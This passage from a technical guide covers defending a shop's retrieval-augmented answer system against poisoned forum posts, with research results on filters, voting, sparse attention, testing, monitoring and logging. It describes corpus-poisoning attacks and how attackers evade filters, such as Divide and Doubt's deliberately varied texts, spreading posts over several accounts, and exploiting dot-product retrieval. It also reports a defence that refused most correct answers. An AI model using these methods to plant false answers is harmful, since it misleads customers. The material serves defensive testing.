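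On clean collections, GuardRAG answered 90% of questions correctly, both with ordinary documents alone and with near-identical copies of correct passages added. With rewordings of correct passages added instead, accuracy fell to 72%, and the filter removed 35.6% of the genuine documents. An attacker could exploit this by posting several accurate rewordings of a help page, so that the filter removes the page along with the posts.

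CoordGuard's false alarms were more frequent. In the mode that always removes a group, it intervened on about 90% of clean questions and removed about half the chunks. The attack's success rate fell from 57.6% to 16.7%, but accuracy on clean questions fell from 32.8% to 19.2%. In 80% of the cases where accuracy suffered, the answer came from a single source, as company policies often do, and that source's passages formed the group.

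The gate is gentler. With one encoder and a threshold that 80% of clean questions scored below, clean accuracy was 31.5% and the attack succeeded 33.1% of the time. The gate can't do much better because the scores of clean and attacked questions overlap. Across seven encoders, an attacked question scored higher than a clean one only 66% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Removing the hostile group usually doesn't restore the right answer either. Li and colleagues looked at the questions where an undefended system gave the attacker's answer. After CoordGuard removed a group, 21.0% of the answers were right, 12.2% were still the attacker's, and most of the rest were wrong in some other way. Refilling the empty slots with relevant passages from a clean part of the collection raised the share of right answers to 40.2%. Refilling from a contaminated part could bring the attack back.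 The shop should refill from its help centre, which is clean because only staff write it.

For the shop, a group of very similar forum posts is most useful as a reason for someone to check the accounts behind them. Deleting the group automatically could remove twelve honest complaints about the same broken sole.

### Hostile texts planned to look different

An attacker who expects a grouping filter can write texts that agree in their conclusion and little else. Rewording alone defeats filters that compare words, but reworded texts often keep the same style and give the same reasons. Chen and colleagues designed *Divide and Doubt* to avoid these similarities. In the Divide part, a language model assigns each text a different kind of document and a different line of support, keeping a list of those already used. A second model checks that each text supports the false claim by itself, and software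 rejects texts that share too much wording.

In the Doubt part, the attacker writes one text that questions the evidence for the correct answer, for instance by calling its origin uncertain or its scope limited. The text then describes a later check that supports the false answer, without ever stating the correct one. In the shop example, the attacker might write one post as a customer's story, another as a comparison of several shops' terms, and a third suggesting that some help pages describe an older scheme.

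They planted five texts per question in systems that retrieve five, and counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the false claim and omitted the correct one. The table shows averages over three reader models on 100 HotpotQA questions, for an attacker with no access to the retriever.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Divide and Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 91% |
| TrustRAG (grouping) | 2% | 29% |
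| SeCon-RAG (grouping) | 2% | 26% |
| RobustRAG (voting) | 68% | 70% |
| ReliabilityRAG (voting) | 93% | 92% |

The planned differences had little effect on the voting results, since an attacker who can fill every slot already has enough votes to win. But they greatly weakened the grouping filters. When the attacker had access to the retriever, attack success rates against the two filters rose to 36% and 38%. The attacker needed no feedback from the defences. Both filters still stopped most of the attacks.

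Chen and colleagues didn't test the same plan against the newer filters GuardRAG and CoordGuard, so it isn't clear how well it would work against them. Li and colleagues tried something similar by giving each hostile passage its own, incompatible reasons for the same wrong answer. This made the attack stronger against an undefended system, but its success rate against CoordGuard was still 14.4%, almost the same as before. The passages all discussed the subject of the question, so they still formed a group. Texts that a model wrote to be less alike succeeded 29.0% of the time. GuardRAG also did worse against an attacker who could test 15 candidate texts against it and choose the best five. That attack succeeded 23% of the time, and GuardRAG caught only 72% of the hostile documents.

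Varied writing doesn't get around a source cap, so the attacker would still have to open more accounts.

### Blocking attention between chunks

A third approach leaves every chunk in the prompt without counting or grouping them. Each token can draw on the ones before it, so a hostile chunk placed ahead of H1 can change the model's internal representation of H1 before the model generates any output. P1 is most exposed if the shop places it last, directly before the question, because every hostile post then comes before it.

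*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) presents a method that stops retrieved chunks from drawing on one another. A token in a chunk can draw only on the instructions and on earlier tokens in its own chunk, while the question and the answer can still draw on everything. The method changes only the attention mask, the table that determines which tokens can draw on which, and the model needs no retraining to run with it.

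They tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three sets. They report that the change substantially reduced attack success and often improved accuracy under attack. It consistently did better than the existing defences they compared when there was a single hostile document, which makes sense because a lone document has no group to detect. Combining it with a filter worked best against several hostile documents.

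Hostile documents were more effective when they lay close to the genuine ones in the embedding space. The shop's attacker writes about the same rule in similar words, so its posts are probably close to the genuine ones. Blocking attention between chunks also doesn't change how many of them give each period, and the part of the model that writes the answer still receives every 90-day chunk.

Accuracy on clean questions fell when the researchers changed only the mask, but a short round of further training raised it above its original level. An operator who rents a model usually can't change its mask or train it further.

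### Cost and questions that need several chunks

These methods differ in how much extra work they create and in what they do to questions whose answer is spread over several chunks.

| Method | Extra work per question | Effect on clean questions | Combining facts from several chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | One model call per group, plus a final call in the keyword version | From a 3-point gain to an 11-point loss in accuracy | Only within a group |
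| Cordon-MAS | Several agents in sequence | 40% refused | Possible, from extracted claims |
| GuardRAG | Embeddings for ten candidates | 11% of genuine documents removed | Possible, if the documents survive |
| CoordGuard | About 33 milliseconds | 14-point loss, or about 1 with the gate | Possible, if the chunks survive |
| Sparse attention | None beyond the changed mask | Some loss without further training | Possible only while writing the answer |

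Making ten separate calls takes less than ten times as long, because each prompt is short and the calls can run in parallel. Xiang and colleagues measured RobustRAG at 1.16 to 3.65 times the time of ordinary RAG. In Jiao and colleagues' comparison, the two voting methods, RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, used 1,476 and 1,979 tokens per question and took 12.0 and 11.3 seconds. GuardRAG used 408 tokens but still took 7.7 seconds. For the refund period, the shop can avoid the extra calls by having ordinary code extract the number of days from each chunk.

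The loss of reasoning across chunks is harder to avoid with voting. Suppose a customer asks whether they can return a sale jacket after three weeks. P1, H1 and H2, each read alone, lead the model to answer yes. The page that excludes sale items leads it to answer no. The correct answer loses three votes to one, even though there is no attacker. A model that read the four chunks together could see that the exception applies.

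Larger groups help if related chunks happen to fall in the same group. With groups of three, one version of RobustRAG recovered the 7 points of clean accuracy it had lost with single chunks. But ten chunks then make only four groups, and a single hostile chunk can corrupt a whole group, so certified accuracy fell. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage can answer, and suggest splitting harder questions into parts and running a vote on each.

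The shop can choose what goes in each group. If the software always puts a rule and its exceptions in one group, the model can apply them together. The software can also put all of an account's posts in one group, so the account gets one vote however many slots it fills. RobustRAG forms groups by rank alone, so the shop would have to test this arrangement and recalculate the guarantee for it.

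## Testing the limits and monitoring them in use

Each of the shop's limits can fail on its own, and the limits can also interfere with one another, as the forum quota did when it replaced honest posts. The shop should therefore test them together on a copy of the system before launch and keep taking some of the same measurements afterward.

### Varying one factor at a time

The trial with marked posts counted how many slots outsiders could fill. To test how outsiders' posts affect the answers, the tester next plants posts that make false claims. The tester starts with a baseline attack and changes one factor at a time, so that any change in the results can be traced to that factor.

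| Factor | Baseline | Other settings | Limits it tests most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts per question | 5 | 0, 1, 10, 20 | Spare candidates, reserved slots |
| Length of each post | 100 tokens | 400, 2,200 | Token limit |
| Wording | Reworded | Exact copies | Removal of repeats |
| Accounts | 1 | 2, 5 | Source cap, forum quota |
| P1's rank with no attack | 5th | 2nd, outside the top ten | Reserved slots |

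This makes 12 settings, and the shop should run each one twice, once with all the shop's limits off and once with all of them on. The baseline posts are reworded, so the run with five accounts gets past both the copy filter and the cap.

Testing each limit alone isn't enough, because one can change the effect of another. He tested three layers of defence in all eight combinations. The list of approved documents raised accuracy on attacked questions by 43.5 points alone, but by only 14.8 points when a check on the finished answer was also running. The shop has five limits (tokens, reserved slots, copies, cap and quota), which make 32 combinations. For the baseline attack, a smaller plan of 12 runs covers no limits, all five, each limit alone, and each set of four. Counting slots doesn't require the reader model, so the shop can do it for every run and generate answers only for the most important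 ones.

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, recommend saving four answers to each question: with and without hostile text, each with the defence off and on. Comparing the two answers without hostile text shows how much the defence worsens answers for honest customers. The questions for this comparison should include some that no policy covers, such as how to repair a broken zip, because the forum limits harm those answers most. The test questions should also retrieve most of the collection. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) proposes measuring how much of the collection a set of test questions retrieves. At a minimum, every core policy chunk should be retrieved once.

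Answers also vary when the test setup stays the same. When He restarted the system between batches, 8 of 72 items came out differently, and accuracy with no defence ranged from 39% to 47% over three repeats of the same attack. The shop should run "off" and "on" in the same batch and repeat each at least three times.

### Making the test posts realistic

A filter can do well in a test by detecting a feature that real attackers would avoid. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) examined 21 published evaluations of defences and found several with this problem. In one, every genuine text had 100 words and every hostile text had between 119 and 162, so counting words separated the two almost perfectly. In others, the hostile texts contained the exact test question. The hostile posts in the shop's test should match ordinary forum posts in length, layout and style, and some should not repeat the customer's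 question.

After the planned runs, someone who knows all the limits should spend a day or two trying to beat them. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG systems, reports that defences which look successful against a fixed attack routinely fail once the attacker adapts. Against adaptive attackers, one kind of detector missed up to about 96% of hostile documents.

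### Measuring the prompt

The software should take these measurements from the final prompt, after every filter has run:

- **Policy presence** is the share of questions needing a policy chunk whose prompt contains it.
- **Hostile share** is the hostile part of the retrieved text, counted once in slots and once in tokens. When the 2,200-token version of A1 met no limit per chunk, the attacker had 80% of the chunks but 89% of the tokens.
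- **Largest source share** is the share of slots that the biggest source fills.
- **Duplicate rate** is the share of chunks that repeat another chunk already in the prompt.
- **Effective number of sources** describes how evenly the sources share the slots.

The last of these is

N = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of slots that source i fills. Ecologists use the same formula for species. As *The emerging sectoral diversity of startup ecosystems* (2019) explains, it converts an uneven mixture into the number of equally common species that would be just as diverse. Five sources with two slots each give 5. If one source has six slots and four others have one each, there are still five sources, but the effective number is only 2.5.

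In the shop's plain top ten, account A has five slots, the help centre has two, and three other accounts have one each. The squares of their shares add up to 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.32, so the effective number is 1/0.32, or about 3.1.

| Limits in force | P1 present? | Hostile slots | Largest source | Duplicate rate | Effective sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 60% | Account A, 50% | 20% | 3.1 |
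| Policy reserved | Yes | 60% | Account A, 50% | 20% | 2.9 |
| Copies also removed | Yes | 40% | Account A, 30% | 0% | 5.0 |
| One chunk per account as well | Yes | 20% | Help centre, 30% | 0% | 5.6 |
| Forum quota of three as well | Yes | 20% | Help centre, 50% | 0% | 3.1 |
| Cap but no quota, attacker with five accounts | Yes | 40% | Policy and help centre, 20% each | 0% | 7.1 |

The rise from 3.1 to 5.6 reflects a real improvement, but the last two rows show why the shop shouldn't treat a high number as a goal. With the quota, the number falls back to 3.1 because the help centre now fills half the prompt, which is harmless. An attacker who spreads the same posts over five accounts raises it to 7.1 while doubling the hostile share, so a high number is no evidence of safety. A low number is still a reason to check which source is filling the slots.

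Nobody knows which posts are hostile on the live system, so the shop has to track how much of the model's context comes from the forum and how much comes from the largest account.

Monitoring should also count each party's sources across answers. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) found little concentration within single news searches, but a few outlets supplied half of all results across many searches. Similarly, account A could keep to its one slot and still appear in every refund answer for a month. *Web search in Latin America* (2026), which compares AI search with ordinary search engines, has a measure for this. For every pair of answers, the paper divides the number of shared sources by the product of the two source counts. The measure is one divided by the average of these values.

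Suppose each refund answer draws on seven sources, and any two answers share only the policy and the help centre. Each pair of answers scores 2/49, for an effective number of 24.5. If accounts A and B also appear in every answer, each pair scores 4/49 and the effective number halves to about 12. Staff could then use a weekly list of the accounts that appeared in the most answers to see where to look.

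### What attack success rate leaves out

A system can lower its attack success rate by refusing to answer, or by giving a wrong answer other than the one the attacker wanted, so Lee and Kim's four outcomes are a better record. Results from He show how misleading the attack success rate can be on its own. The evidence check in this table uses a second model to test whether the cited text supports the answer, and withholds the answer if it can't confirm that support.

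| Defence | Attack success | Attacked questions refused | Attacked questions answered correctly | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Approved list | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Evidence check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Both | 0.0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

Using both defences lets the fewest attacks succeed, but it gives fewer than half as many correct answers under attack as using no defence. In these runs, the evidence check never identified a false claim as contradicting the evidence. It only marked answers as unconfirmed, including most of the correct ones.

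A defence can also cause failures of its own. For this reason Dahal and Xiong subtract the attacks a defence introduces from those it prevents:

net reduction = prevented − introduced

They tested 100 HotpotQA questions with one hostile passage each, using Llama 3 8B. Their version of TrustRAG prevented the attacker's answer on 20 questions and introduced it on 20 others, for a net reduction of zero. Reading those 40 cases by hand changed the result. Sixteen of the preventions were genuine, but only six of the introductions were, because in the other 14 the model had mentioned the attacker's answer without endorsing it. Having a language model judge all the answers gave a similar picture:

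| Defence | Answers containing the attacker's claim | Answers judged to endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 |
| Instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence | 72 | 61 |

The judge was unsure about another 10 of the TrustRAG answers, so the true figure could be as high as 21. When it gave a definite verdict on endorsement, it agreed with human reviewers in 64 of 69 cases. The bottom row shows that a cautious instruction can do harm. It made a small model worse here, although it helped GPT-5.2 a great deal in the DenialRAG tests.

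The same experiments show why tests need to vary the number of hostile posts. Two detectors that look for unusual patterns in retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when one of the five passages was hostile, but none of 96 when all five could be hostile. Presumably the hostile passage stood out only when there were ordinary passages to compare it with. Grouping filters have the opposite weakness, so a test that used only one number of hostile posts could make either kind of defence look excellent.

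### A benchmark of 13 attacks and 7 defences

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), is the broadest published comparison. They ran 13 attacks and 7 defences on five standard question sets and ten expanded versions of them. The attacks worked well on the standard sets and much less well on the expanded ones. None of the defences gave robust protection, and TrustRAG reduced accuracy. More elaborate designs were also vulnerable, including systems that search several times, hold conversations or act as agents.

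The benchmark is a good source of attacks for the shop's own tests, but its scores won't predict the shop's results. According to *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, the benchmark's hostile texts contain the exact target question, and it has no comparison run without that clue. Results also depend on the retriever's settings. Two of the attacks, BadRAG and Phantom, became much more successful when the retriever compared embeddings by dot product instead of cosine. Dot product also depends on an embedding's magnitude, which gives an attacker another way to raise a score. A developer could switch to dot product with one line of configuration and not think of it as a security decision.

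### What to log for each answer

When a customer arrives at the returns desk with a 90-day answer, staff need to find out where it came from. *RAGOps* (2025), a guide to running RAG systems, recommends recording what goes into and comes out of every component, in a form that staff can trace to particular versions of the data. For the shop, each record should hold:

- the question, the answer and the final prompt exactly as the software sent it
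- the versions of the index, encoder, reranker, reader model, standing instructions and limits
- every candidate's identifier, source, length, score and rank, including candidates that didn't reach the prompt
- the reason for admitting or skipping each candidate, such as "copy of A1" or "account A is full"

Existing tools cover parts of this. *ragR* (2026), a package for the R programming language, returns the answer with the retrieved chunks, the final prompt and the model's identifier. llmshieldr's *RAG Pipeline* describes another R package, which writes a report on each retrieved chunk and can either drop a blocked chunk or stop and escalate the question. Neither description includes a count of slots per source, so the shop would have to add one.

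The final prompt is the most important item to save. When He left a genuine amendment off the approved list, the filter kept out all of its chunks, but captured prompts showed that its wording still got in through the graph descriptions for 14 of 16 questions. A saved prompt also preserves a forum post that its author has since deleted. Because customers paste personal details into their questions, the shop should restrict access to the full records and delete them after a fixed period. It can keep the counts for longer.

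### When to test again

| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| Splitter, encoder, similarity measure or reranker | Slot counts at all 12 settings, and any similarity thresholds |
| Reader model or standing instructions | Answers to the saved test prompts |
| New source of outside text, or easier registration | Marked posts, and the settings for accounts |
| Loading or filtering code | Tests with known copies and known sources |
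| New policy, or a large increase in the collection | Policy presence and clean questions |

Rerankers belong on this list because adding one can strongly weaken older attacks, as *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* also found. Replacing the reranker with a faster model could therefore undo some of that protection.

Growth in the collection is easier to overlook because it involves no code change. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) found that a larger collection can change a system's answers even when average quality barely moves. The shop should therefore compare answers question by question, and repeat the questions on the old index because some answers would have changed even without the growth.

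To separate real changes from chance, the shop can run the same questions several times on an unchanged system and record how much each measure varies. *Re:CAP* (2026), which checks how much relevant material a RAG system retrieves, does this. Two of its measures varied by 0.47% and 1.46% between runs, so a larger shift points to a change in retrieval, such as a refreshed index or a new encoder. For a noisier measure, it treats any change smaller than about twice the normal variation as unresolved.

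### How a filter stops working unnoticed

tianpan.co's *The RAG Dedup Step That Broke Silently and Flooded Your Top-K* describes a typical case, though without measurements. A filter converted text to lower case before hashing it. During a tidy-up of the code, an engineer accidentally removed that step from one of the places that used it. The filter kept running, but it now let in a second copy of any paragraph that appeared with different capitals. The only relevant test checked that the function returned some text, which it still did.

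The same paragraph appeared three times in the prompt, but the usual monitoring showed nothing wrong. Each copy was relevant to the question, so relevance scores stayed high. Response times didn't change, and answer quality changed so little that the team would take it for noise. Someone had to read the prompt to find the repetition.

The shop can catch this sooner by keeping a few known cases on its test copy: two posts that differ only in capitals, an account with three posts on one subject, and an expired policy page. A daily job runs the matching questions and raises an alarm if the wrong chunks reach the prompt. On the live system, a separate program should calculate the duplicate rate from saved prompts. It shouldn't share the filter's code for preparing text, or the same bug could make both miss the duplicates.

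The number of chunks each filter removes per day is also worth monitoring for sudden drops and increases. If the copy filter usually removes 200 and suddenly removes none, it has probably stopped working. An increase can be just as serious. For example, if an update to the help centre erased its source field, the software would treat all its pages as one "unknown" source, and the cap would admit only one of them. When a filter crashes or times out, the software should leave out forum posts for that question instead of admitting them unchecked.

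### Acceptance checklist

The shop should write down its thresholds before it sees any results, as He did. In this list, "calculated" means the figure follows from the limits, "measured" means it comes from tests on the shop's own system, and "judgement" means another operator could reasonably choose differently.

| Check | Threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| P1 in the prompt for refund questions, at every attack setting | 100% | Judgement |
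| Hostile chunks, with any number of accounts | At most 3 of 10 | Calculated from the forum quota |
| Hostile tokens | At most 1,200 of 4,000 | Calculated from the quota and token limit |
| Exact copies in the prompt | None | Calculated from the copy filter |
| Similarity threshold for reworded posts, if the shop uses one | The value that best separates pairs marked by staff | Measured |
| Wrong refund period under attack | None in 300 questions | Judgement |
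| Loss of accuracy on clean questions | Less than 5 points, allowing for chance | Judgement |
| Extra refusals on clean questions | At most 2 points | Judgement |
| Alarm on a live measure | Twice its normal variation | Variation measured, multiple a judgement |
| Known test cases handled correctly | Every day | Judgement |

Sample size limits how much the results can prove. With no wrong answers in 100 questions, the 95% interval that Dahal and Xiong use for single rates allows a true error rate of up to 3.7%, and with none in 300, up to 1.3%. That assumes the questions are separate, since 300 rewordings of one question about refunds would provide much less evidence. The accuracy check also needs a large sample. In He's test, the approved list passed a five-point margin by only 0.36 points, even though measured accuracy hadn't fallen.
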